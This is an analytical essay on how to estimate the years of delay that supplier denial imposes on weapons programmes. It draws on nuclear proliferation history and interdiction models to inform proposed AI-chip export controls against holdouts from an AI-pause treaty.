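# Estimating how many years supplier denial delays a weapons or technology programme

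## What a delay figure claims

In supplier denial, the states or firms that make a needed item refuse to sell or transfer it to a particular state. Governments have practised it for decades against nuclear and missile programmes, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial-intelligence chips. Officials and analysts often express the effect as the number of years the refusal delayed the programme.

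That number matters for a decision that some AI researchers want governments to prepare for. If the countries that make AI chips agreed to stop building more capable AI systems and one state, a holdout, declined to join, the coalition could refuse to sell it chips. Before relying on that refusal, the members would have to estimate how long it would keep the holdout below the level of capability they fear. They would need a second plan almost at once if the delay were two years, but could spend a decade on safety research first if it were fifteen.

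### A pause enforced through chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in some detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers regard superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. The treaty's members, led by the United States and China, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation), supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and control exports of AI chips and of the inputs for making them. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The halt they have in mind might last decades.

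A post about holdouts by the MIRI Technical Governance Team makes the case for relying on refusal. Very few firms can make the essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on a chip, TSMC fabricates almost all the processors, and three companies dominate the supply of special memory. A holdout's existing chips would meanwhile wear out and go out of date. The team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art hardware if China, the United States and their close allies were all in the coalition. It concedes that a holdout might find training methods that need less compute. It expects this to take a compute-poor state "many years", but gives no calculation to support that estimate.

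The effects of denying chips and of denying the machines that make them would also last for different lengths of time. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on one article of a draft treaty, recommends tighter rules for the machines, because a chip typically works for only a few years while a factory can produce chips for many. Under a related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that had not satisfied the safeguards of a new international agency.

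Under MIRI's plan, China would help refuse supplies to others, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants supplies refused to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress because "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and that a Chinese technology commentator objected that he wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, keeps both aims and calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable. An estimate for a state with no chip industry would be of little use for China, which has one, so anyone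 quoting a delay has to name the state it applies to.

A delay estimate also depends on whether the refusal would hold, so it has to account for supplies that still get through. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea of American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because soaring demand makes the controls hard to enforce. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets.

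### The difference between two dates

Delay has a short definition:

D = T(denied) − T(not denied)

T(denied) is the date on which a programme reaches some milestone while suppliers refuse to sell to it. T(not denied), the counterfactual, is the date on which the same programme would have reached the same milestone had they sold. The comparison holds the leaders, budget, engineers and motive fixed and changes only the supply.

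A delay figure is the date a programme reached its goal minus an estimate of when it would have done so if suppliers had not refused it. A historian may find the first date in an archive or a seismic record, but the second can only be estimated because it never happened. Any error in that estimate changes the delay figure by the same number of years. If an analyst estimates that a programme would have taken twelve years without denial and is wrong by a quarter, the error is three years, which is more than a true delay of two.

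A coalition planning ahead has less to work with than the historian, because it wants T(denied) for a programme that has not finished and may not have started. It has to rearrange the formula, forecasting when the holdout would finish with free access to chips and adding a delay taken from other cases, so neither term is observed.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, already described the benefits of export controls, and their ultimate effectiveness, as "hard to measure". It posed almost the same counterfactual as the formula, asking how much less money and time weapons of mass destruction would take if every material and tool for making them were readily traded. It answered with a list of conditions rather than a number of years: the sophistication of the weapon, the buyer's industrial level, how widely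 available the goods are, how well exporting states cooperate and how well each enforces its rules. It still concluded that controls "may buy important time". Sokolski, an advocate of controls who had run a Pentagon office working on missile proliferation, likewise wrote in *Proliferation* (1994) of "buying time" for diplomacy and other policies. Neither phrase comes with a quantity, so the agreement between the two works doesn't help in estimating how much time controls buy.

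### Bomb material and the supplier groups

Most of the history of supplier denial concerns nuclear weapons. A bomb requires either enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share, usually to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out chemically. A state needs only one of these routes to work, so the date of its first bomb depends on whichever finishes first. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Pakistan had to abandon its efforts to produce plutonium when outside help ended, while its enrichment programme continued through theft, smuggling and the black market. Losing the plutonium route delayed Pakistan's first bomb only if enrichment was slower than that route would have been, and then only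 by the difference.

Three groups of supplier states recur in this history:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates nuclear exports; in 1992 its members extended controls to dual-use goods (those with civilian and military applications), and they undertake not to undercut one another's refusals.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime began as an informal agreement among exporting states to control goods useful for making missiles.
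- CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, restricted sales of advanced Western technology to the Soviet bloc and other Communist states until its members abolished it in 1994.

Unlike the other two, CoCom existed to preserve a Western lead across many technologies at once. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* states that the purpose of such controls is to "prevent or delay" improvements in Warsaw Pact forces. No single day would have marked CoCom's failure in the way that a first nuclear test marks the failure of nuclear controls. A chip-based pause with a fixed capability limit resembles the nuclear case in this respect.

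### One programme, nine delays

An invented example shows how much the definition leaves unspecified. A state commissions a secret study of nuclear weapons in 1970, approves a budget in 1974 and starts building an enrichment plant in 1977. Suppliers refuse to help throughout. The state tests a device in 1986, has its first deliverable weapon in 1990 and has ten in 1996. No one disputes these dates, though the dates for real programmes are usually less certain.

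An analyst could estimate the undenied dates under three meanings of "not denied". Under partial controls, suppliers withhold complete plants but sell the parts. Under free sale, the state can buy anything at the market price. Under active help, a friendly government supplies the plant and the bomb design.

| Comparison | First test (actual: 1986) | First deliverable weapon (actual: 1990) | Ten weapons (actual: 1996) |
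|---|---|---|---|
| Partial controls | 1984, so D = 2 years | 1987, so D = 3 years | 1991, so D = 5 years |
| Free sale | 1981, so D = 5 years | 1983, so D = 7 years | 1986, so D = 10 years |
| Active help | 1979, so D = 7 years | 1980, so D = 10 years | 1982, so D = 14 years |

The same history can correctly yield delay estimates from two years to fourteen. The bottom row measures the value of having a patron. It would credit a supplier with fourteen years of delay for declining to act as one, although the supplier's refusal to sell at the market price accounts for at most ten.

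Why does the delay grow from left to right? A refusal that holds up one component and then ceases to matter would shift every later date by the same amount. In the example, denial also leaves the state with a smaller plant. It takes six years to go from one weapon to ten, a rate of 1.5 a year, where free sale would have allowed three a year. The delay at ten weapons is the delay at the first plus the extra time on the other nine:

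D(10) = 7 + 9 × (1/1.5 − 1/3) = 10 years

A delay measured at a first test can understate the effect of denial on an arsenal. A chip coalition must similarly choose whether to measure delay to a holdout's first training run above the limit or to the point when the holdout has enough chips to run the resulting model on a large scale.

The start date comes in by a less obvious door. It does not appear in the definition at all. It appears when the analyst estimates T(not denied) by taking a starting year S and adding L, the usual length of programmes with free access to supplies, so that

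D = T(denied) − S − L

If L is seven years and the count starts at the 1974 budget, the programme would have tested in 1981 under free sale, so the delay is five years, as in the table. Counting from the 1970 study makes the delay nine years, and counting from the 1977 groundbreaking makes it two. Each year the analyst moves S later shortens D by a year, and each year earlier lengthens it by a year. The analyst can guard against this only by counting the comparison programmes from the same kind of event, which requires knowing the dates of their budgets and groundbreakings. Historians dispute these dates for many real programmes.

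### Lag, added cost and breakout time

Lag is how far a state is behind the leader at one moment, whatever the cause. If lag means the follower's arrival date minus the leader's, then the delay, D, is the lag with denial minus the lag without it, provided denial does not change the leader's date. The lag therefore equals the delay only if the follower would have arrived at the same time as the leader without denial. A state seven months behind under controls might have been five months behind without them, in which case the controls delayed it by two months.

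Writers on AI treaties often start from the lag between the leading country and its nearest follower. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues write that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. The lag is a reasonable rough guess at how long a one-sided pause would last before someone overtook the leader, as long as the follower keeps up its pace. But it is not an estimate of the delay caused by withholding chips, because it also reflects differences in money, talent, data and starting date.

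Added cost is easier to demonstrate than delay and can be mistaken for it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that even under leaky controls, a buyer must find an unscrupulous seller, may not get the quantities it needs, may go without servicing and spare parts, may have to use a costlier production method, and risks alerting exporting states to the programme. A rich and determined government can overcome some of these problems by paying more. If it pays triple but finishes on the same day as it would have without the controls, D is zero. Missing spare parts can still cause delay, because paying more may not recover the months a plant stands idle.

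Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb, once it decided to, with the plants and stocks it already has. Denial might hold up an enrichment plant for eight years, and the finished plant might then produce a bomb's worth in three months. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who took the three months for the delay would badly misjudge the controls. Finke works out something very like a breakout time for AI, which starts after denial has failed. In the scenario, a state outside the agreement that was previously far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice.

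### Unfinished programmes and hand-picked targets

An analyst estimating the missing date from other countries' experience faces two statistical problems. One is censoring, which means that the end date is unknown for some programmes because the state gave up or the records stop while work is still going on.

Condor II, Sokolski's favourite success, is an example. It was a ballistic missile project based in Argentina and meant for Egyptian and Iraqi customers. Western governments used export licensing to find and stop shipments to it, and by his account this worked so well that diplomats could get Egypt and Argentina to agree to halt the programme. Because the programme was halted, there is no T(denied) to put into the formula. It would also be unsafe to credit the controls with an infinite delay, because diplomacy helped end the project and it might have ended for other reasons.

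Leaving out unfinished programmes distorts the average, because denial may have worked best in those cases. Suppose five programmes face denial. Three succeed after 10, 12 and 14 years, and two stop without success after 15 and 18 years. The three successes took 12 years on average. If the other two had continued until they succeeded, the average for all five would exceed 13.8 years, the mean of the five figures, by an unknown amount.

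The other problem is selection, because suppliers do not refuse buyers at random. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded that American licence reviews for nuclear-related goods depended closely on whether the buyer belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason to stay out of it. Refused and supplied states therefore differ before any refusal takes effect. Suppose refused states took twelve years on average and supplied states took nine, an apparent delay of three years. If the refused states were unusually determined and would have needed only seven years with supplies, the true delay is five years. If they were poorer and would have needed eleven, the true delay is one year. Adding more cases chosen in the same way would make the three-year figure look more precise without making it more accurate.

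Delay estimates also depend on which programmes can be studied. A government that was deterred by the cost of doing everything alone never started a programme, so estimates leave out what may be the strongest effect of refusal. Detection probably biases estimates in the other direction, making refusal look more effective. The programmes that refusal can hurt most are those that depend on imports, and these are easier to notice than self-reliant ones because illicit purchases alert exporting states.

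## Comparing how long programmes took

The easiest way to estimate the missing date is to compare programmes in other countries. An analyst lists the states that have tried to build a nuclear weapon, dates the start and finish of each programme, and separates the programmes that could get outside supplies from those that could not. The difference between the two groups' average durations is the estimated delay. The analyst doesn't need to know how a centrifuge works, and scholars have already published the dates.

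### Seven years before 1970, seventeen years after

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), a study of why some bomb projects run better than others, contains a much-discussed set of timelines. Hymans counts seventeen dedicated projects, those in which a state's leaders had decided to build a bomb rather than merely explore the idea. He takes most of his dates from two other political scientists, Singh and Way. He measures each project from the leaders' decision to the first successful explosion or, for the few states that did not test, to the point when working weapons entered service.

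All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. The United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France six each, China nine, India ten and Israel fifteen. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote: South Africa after five years, Pakistan after eighteen and North Korea after twenty-nine. He gives the average time to success as about seven years for the earlier group and about seventeen for the later one. Hymans does not attribute this ten-year gap to suppliers' refusal to sell, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear supplier group formed a few years later.

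The later average is based on only three countries. Excluding North Korea lowers it to 11.5 years and narrows the gap to about four years, while excluding South Africa raises it to 23.5 years and widens the gap to about sixteen.

### The projects that never finished

The seventeen-year average also omits every project that had not produced a bomb. Syria's project ended after six years, South Korea's after eight, Iraq's after nine, Brazil's after twelve, Yugoslavia's after thirteen and Libya's after thirty-three. Iran's had not ended after twenty-six years. The estimated size of the slowdown depends heavily on how an analyst treats these censored cases.

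| Measure, from Hymans's dates | Began before 1970 | Began since 1970 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the projects that finished | 7.6 years | 17.3 years | 9.8 years |
| Median, if an unfinished project never finishes | 6 years | never reached | no finite figure |
| Median, if an unfinished project is censored | 6 years | 29 years | 23 years |
| Years of effort per successful project | 7.6 years | 53 years | 45 years |

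The second row is a simple count. A median needs half the projects to finish, and only three of the ten did. The third row uses the standard method for censored data, which counts only the projects still running at each success. Ten were running when South Africa succeeded in its fifth year, so nine-tenths remained without a bomb. Four had lasted to year eighteen when Pakistan succeeded, which leaves three-quarters of the nine-tenths. Two had lasted to year twenty-nine when North Korea succeeded, which leaves half of that share, or about a third (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5). The median is therefore year twenty-nine, when the share without a bomb first drops below a half. It depends on two projects, North Korea's and Libya's. The method also assumes that the abandoned projects would have done as well as the surviving ones if they had continued, which is doubtful because governments are more likely to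 give up on a project that is going badly. The last row divides the 159 years that the ten states spent in total by their three successes.

So the ten-year figure may well understate how much slower bomb-making became, but the contrast in success rates depends on which programmes are counted. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) dates a programme from the year the highest decision-maker authorised it or, for secretive states, the year nuclear activity noticeably increased. Its list includes wartime Germany and Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and an early Yugoslav programme, none of which produced a bomb. It also splits India's effort in two, because Indira Gandhi revoked the first project in 1966 and authorised another in 1972. By these codings, the success rate fell from six in twelve for programmes begun before 1970 to four in twelve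 for those begun afterwards, counting North Korea's later test, instead of from seven in seven to three in ten.

Hymans would answer that Germany, Sweden and Taiwan never made a dedicated attempt, and that Germany and Japan were in any case defeated in war before they could finish. He also maintains that other lists of dedicated projects show the same trends. Jo and Gartzke's dates support this for durations, with successful programmes averaging 7.5 years before 1970 and 16.5 years after. But the second average drops to 13 years if India's later project ends with its 1974 explosion instead of in 1988, when Jo and Gartzke judge that India had weapons ready for quick assembly.

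### What else changed after 1970

The gap would measure denial only if the early projects had been supplied and the later ones refused, and they don't divide that way. In the early group, China and Israel received help, as did Britain, which worked with the United States in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first bombs. In the later group, Libya could buy almost anything. As Hymans (2013) recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant in 1997, along with blueprints for a bomb. Libya gave up in 2003, and the inspectors who came to collect the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates. A shortage of willing sellers had little to do with Libya's thirty-three years of failure, at least towards the end.

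The time a programme would take without denial also changed. Physicists and engineers had published much of what the first projects had to discover, and most of the later states had run a research reactor before they decided to seek a bomb. Both should have made the later programmes faster. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, Reed and Stillman, who thought any well-industrialised society could build a bomb in under three years. If a late starter would have needed three years without denial, the seventeen-year average would imply a delay of fourteen years instead of ten.

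Most of the later states were developing countries, though, and few of them met Reed and Stillman's description. A weaker industrial base would have slowed them with or without denial. Hymans doubts that money was the obstacle. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars in the 1980s and failed. Income per head at the start of a project averaged $3,773 (in 1990 international dollars) in the states that got the bomb and $5,520 in those that did not. However, those averages compare successful projects with failed ones, not early projects with late ones. They also don't measure the supply of machine tools or trained technicians, which a government can lack even when it has plenty of money.

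Hymans also does not give the treaty most of the credit for the slowdown. He argues that its safeguards, inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and that Western intelligence services did not know of Iraq's huge project until after the 1991 Gulf War, yet the slowdown was already clear by then. This is a good argument against treating denial as the main cause, but it does not show that denial added no delay. Hymans describes the Iraqi programme as "abjectly dependent on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", and leaky export controls leave buyers dealing with that sort of supplier.

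States also went about the work differently. Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguishes states that sprint for a bomb from those that hedge or hide, and argues that the choice affects their chance of success. A hidden programme might go slowly because it has to keep its sites small and its staff few, even if it can buy what it wants. It is not obvious whether to count this delay as an effect of denial, because a state may hide to get round export controls or for fear of an air strike, and the controls slow it only in the first case.

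### Management, and the argument over it

Hymans's own explanation is that the later projects were badly run. He borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and established institutions discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one man rules through personal loyalty, and officials expect him to interfere. Hymans argues that scientists work well when their managers give them ample resources, leave them in control of their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. A dictator who badly wants a bomb tends to threaten and reorganise them instead, so management gets worse the more he wants it.

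Hymans examines China closely because it looks like a counterexample. It was poor, isolated and under Mao's personal rule, but it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after it began and three years ahead of its own target. He credits this speed to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded its scientists from political campaigns. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, and officials sent many of the country's leading nuclear scientists and engineers to work on farms. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, China would not have finished in time and would probably still have had no bomb a decade later.

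If Hymans is right, a supplier who had held up the Chinese project by three years would have postponed the bomb by twelve or more. An analyst who applied a three-year delay from another country to China would then have underestimated the delay by at least nine years, and could not have known this beforehand.

Hymans uses Iraq as his example of failure. In nearly a decade, it produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated in 1997 that an uninterrupted Iraqi project might have produced a bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that was too optimistic about Iraq's progress. He also objects to imagining an uninterrupted project at all. A useful counterfactual changes history as little as possible, and this one requires removing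 the invasion of Kuwait, which sprang from Saddam Hussein's own character and political needs. Supposing that an official had granted a single export licence instead of refusing it easily meets this standard, but supposing twenty years of "free sale" by every supplier at once is harder to justify.

Reviewers of Hymans's book accepted that projects had slowed down and that bad management was part of the reason. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects their reviews and Hymans's reply. Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear assistance, pointed out that the Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state and still ran the second-fastest project in history. The United States ran the fastest, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann also thought that Hymans had dismissed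 rival explanations on the evidence of a few cases. For instance, it is hard to explain the Americans' speed without mentioning that their leaders were fighting a world war. Hymans claims that management explains at least as much as export controls and safeguards do. Fuhrmann allowed that this might be true, but found that the case studies did not establish it because Hymans never tested the explanations against one another.

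Kampani, another reviewer, criticised the analysis of the Iraqi case. Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress, partly because their chief compartmentalised information and preferred an untried design to a proven enrichment method. Kampani also blamed a lack of skilled people and a weak industrial base, and asked why the same regime had managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

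Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome, as Nie did, and that states lie along a spectrum between Weber's two types. He agreed that researchers should measure how much management matters relative to other causes, but said too little had been written about most of those causes to test them properly. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a well-run project in a badly run state counts as an exception rather than as evidence against it.

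No one in the dispute has worked out how many of the ten years were due to management, so no one can subtract them and attribute the rest to supplier denial. Hymans also argues that well-managed projects benefit greatly from foreign help, while poorly managed ones benefit far less and may even suffer. If he is right, refusing supplies would delay a well-run programme by many years and a badly run one hardly at all, so an average of the two delays would be a poor estimate for either programme.

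### Six programmes, two sets of dates

Sorting programmes by the help they received is better than sorting them by decade. France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China before withdrawing, and China helped Pakistan. Britain, France and India had little or no comparable help. If outside help saves time, the second group should have taken longer.

The analyst first needs dates for each programme, but scholars disagree about these and even about which states had a programme. Singh and Way say Argentina pursued a bomb from 1978 to 1990, and Jo and Gartzke say from 1976 to 1990. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date Argentina's nuclear activity from 1968 to 1990 but find little sign that it wanted weapons, and Hymans excludes it altogether. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, set out to reconcile such lists, but one announcement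 of his paper gives seventeen countries with weapons programmes and another gives sixteen.

A programme's finishing date depends on how success is defined. *Country position on nuclear weapons* (Our World in Data, 2024), which draws on Bleek, counts a state as having nuclear weapons once it has a device it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient, so India's 1974 explosion would not count by itself. The table compares the dates that Hymans takes from Singh and Way with Jo and Gartzke's. In both columns, the British, French and Chinese programmes finish with their first tests.

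| Programme | Singh and Way, as used by Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (assisted) | 1958–1973, 15 years | 1955–1966, 11 years |
| China (assisted) | 1955–1964, 9 years | 1956–1964, 8 years |
| Pakistan (assisted) | 1972–1990, 18 years | 1972–1987, 15 years |
| **Assisted average** | **14.0 years** | **11.3 years** |
| Britain (largely unassisted) | 1946–1952, 6 years | 1941–1952, 11 years |
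| France (largely unassisted) | 1954–1960, 6 years | 1954–1960, 6 years |
| India (largely unassisted) | 1964–1974, 10 years | 1972–1988, 16 years |
| **Unassisted average** | **7.3 years** | **11.0 years** |
| **Unassisted minus assisted** | **−6.7 years** | **−0.3 years** |

The left-hand column, taken at face value, means that going without help made the bomb arrive almost seven years sooner. In the right-hand column, the effect is about zero. Hardly anyone believes the first result, which is a reason to distrust the method even where its results are more plausible.

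Some of the disputed dates rest on thin evidence. Jo and Gartzke date Pakistan's finish to 1987 because A. Q. Khan strongly hinted that year that it could make a weapon. They date Israel's to 1966, when it had the components ready to assemble, but cite a historian who puts its first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969. Changing India's dates alone can reverse the sign of the gap. Jo and Gartzke's codebook gives two possible starts for India, 1964 and 1972, and two possible finishes, 1974 and 1988. With their dates for the other five countries unchanged, the gap is −5.0 years if India's programme ran from 1972 to 1974, −2.3 for 1964 to 1974, −0.3 for 1972 to 1988 and +2.3 for 1964 to 1988. If denial delays programmes, the gap would be expected to be positive, and it is positive only for the last pair of dates.

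Dropping one country at a time is another check on whether a result belongs to the group or to one of its members.

| Country dropped | Gap, Singh and Way | Gap, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| Israel | −6.2 | −0.5 |
| China | −9.2 | −2.0 |
| Pakistan | −4.7 | +1.5 |
| Britain | −6.0 | −0.3 |
| France | −6.0 | +2.2 |
| India | −8.0 | −2.8 |

With Jo and Gartzke's dates, removing France makes help appear to shorten a programme by about two years, while removing India makes it appear to lengthen one by almost three. In the Singh and Way column, the sign stays the same whichever country is removed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the twenty ways to label three of the six countries as assisted, four give a gap of at least 6.7 years in one direction or the other, so a gap this large would occur one time in five if the labels were assigned at random.

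Assisted programmes may come out slower partly because a long programme has more time to find a patron. Britain and France finished within six years of their decisions, by Hymans's dates, while Pakistan had been at work for most of a decade before Chinese help arrived. Counting all of Pakistan's years as "assisted" attributes to the help slow years that came before it. Kroenig's regression partly avoids this problem by following each state year by year. Another reason is that states that can manage alone have less need to ask for help.

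Some countries labelled as unassisted did have outside help. Britain worked on the Manhattan Project during the war, and Fuhrmann counts India among the states that clearly benefited from peaceful nuclear assistance. Moving India to the assisted group changes the gap on Jo and Gartzke's dates from −0.3 years to −4.0. France had no patron, but in the 1950s it could buy ordinary industrial equipment with few of the controls that Pakistan later faced, so the six years it took are a poor guide to how long a supplier could have delayed it.

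## Estimating delay from the engineering steps

Other countries' programmes are a poor guide to when a weapons programme would have finished without the denial, so some analysts estimate that date from the programme's own tasks. They list the tasks, estimate how long each would take with and without the refused item, and work out when the whole programme would finish in each case. This method doesn't need a second country for comparison, but it requires much more knowledge of how the work is done.

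### Slack and the critical path

Some tasks have to wait for others, while some can go on side by side. The longest chain of tasks that must follow one another is the critical path, and it sets the finishing date. Tasks off that path have slack, which is how far they can slip before they hold up the whole programme. For one refused item, the rule is

delay = max(0, extra time to replace it − slack)

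If a state needs an extra 2.5 years to make a part it cannot buy, and the task has one year of slack, the programme finishes 1.5 years late. With three years of slack, it would finish on time.

Suppose a state can do three jobs at once and needs all of them before it can make a bomb:

| Job | Time with free supply | Slack | Extra time under denial | Delay if suppliers refuse only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
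| Enrichment plant | 8 years | none | 1 year | 1 year |
| Uranium supply | 7 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Bomb design | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | none |

If suppliers refuse all three, the jobs take 9, 9.5 and 7 years. The programme finishes after 9.5 years instead of 8, so the delay is 1.5 years. Adding up the extra time on each job would give 5.5 years, and adding up the programme delays that each refusal would cause on its own would give 2.5. Hold-ups add in full only when they fall one after another on the critical path, as when a state has to build its own machine tools before it can start making parts with them.

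A government will change its plans when a supplier refuses it. Skroch (2004), in *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, modelled a programme that could switch to other technical routes and speed up its critical tasks. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelled a contest between one side that has limited means to delay tasks and wants to hold up the project as long as possible, and another that wants to finish it as soon as possible. An analyst who ignores the government's response will overestimate the delay.

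*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) describes a study led by Harney, a co-author of that model. His team listed 196 tasks between a stock of uranium ore concentrate and six finished weapons, and estimated that the work would take 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash programme. A state that had planned on the normal pace could therefore make up as much as 78 weeks, or a year and a half, by switching to a crash programme. This would cancel the whole delay in the example above. A state already running a crash programme could not speed up in this way, so the same refusal could delay it more.

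Uncertainty about how long tasks will take has the opposite effect. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* deals with this case, in which the side causing the delay may fix its plan beforehand or adapt as it learns more. Slowing a job that has slack on average can still delay the programme, because that job may finish last. For example, one job might be equally likely to take six years or ten, and another, independently, five or nine. If a refusal adds a year to the second job, the average time until both are finished rises from 8.75 years to 9, a delay of three months. An estimate based only on each job's average length, eight years and seven, would show no delay.

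### Nations X, Y and Z

American officials had a schedule of this kind in the 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programme, worried that the gas centrifuge would let many more states enrich uranium in secret. A centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and a plant needs many centrifuges working together. Analysts at Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, estimated how long hypothetical countries would take to build a small plant and produce enough material for one weapon. They sorted the countries by industrial strength into groups X, Y and Z.

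The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the 1960 estimates from the first study. The analysts revised them in 1964, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) summarised the new figures for the White House.

| Group | Examples in 1964 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American information | 1964, with it | Value of the information |
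|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Y | Brazil, Israel, India | 6.5 years | 12 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| Z | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years, with an X country's help | probably not possible alone | 9 years | no finite figure |

The last column estimates the delay from denying one item, knowledge. It implies that secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years and a half-industrialised one by five. The second figure is less certain than it looks. The summary gives twelve years for group Y without American information, but the National Security Archive's guide gives nine, which would reduce the delay from secrecy to two years.

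The AEC therefore stopped giving private companies its new centrifuge technology and stopped sharing production technology with Britain. It also persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own work, though the Germans strongly resisted a formal agreement.

The figures cover only the denial of knowledge. The analysts expected a Y country to import some of its equipment, and a Z country to buy finished centrifuges, almost everything else in the plant and the services of foreign advisers. They did not estimate how long either country would take if suppliers refused the hardware as well. They also left out the time to design a weapon, assuming that a state could do this while it built the plant without delaying the programme.

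The estimates also seem to assume that a country can hire and build as widely as it likes, so that a bigger plant costs more but takes no longer. For an X country that already had the blueprints, the analysts considered two models of centrifuge and two sizes of plant, one with ten times the output of the other. The operating workforce ranged from 153 people, 18 of them technical staff, to 1,616 people, 71 of them technical staff. Yet the time to the first weapon's material was five years in all four cases. That is less plausible for a country with few engineers, where the same people have to do one job after another.

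Pakistan offers a rough check. It was in group Z, and A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s. Adding nine years gives the mid-1980s, a little before the 1987 date that Jo and Gartzke give for Pakistan's first weapon. The dates are fairly close, but the stolen designs were European, and Pakistan bought equipment from several foreign suppliers. Because the programme got much of what it needed, the check is little help in estimating how long full denial would have delayed it.

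### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, thinks the engineering has become so easy that refusing to sell centrifuge technology no longer stops anyone. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on secret American and British government studies (Kemp 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*). He selected cases by technology rather than motive, so they include countries such as Italy and Sweden that never built a bomb. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he put the number of programmes at 21 and said he and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

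He found that most of these countries had succeeded without outside help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty built enrichment facilities on their own and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), citing the same study, instead counts fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

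*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons (2025)* quotes Kemp as writing that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. By comparison, the wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older process, employed some 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp's evidence on time includes Union Carbide's experiments, in which a team of no more than fifteen people took fifteen months to master the centrifuge, make all its parts and run a group of centrifuges together, according to an earlier history by Kemp that the National Security Archive cites.

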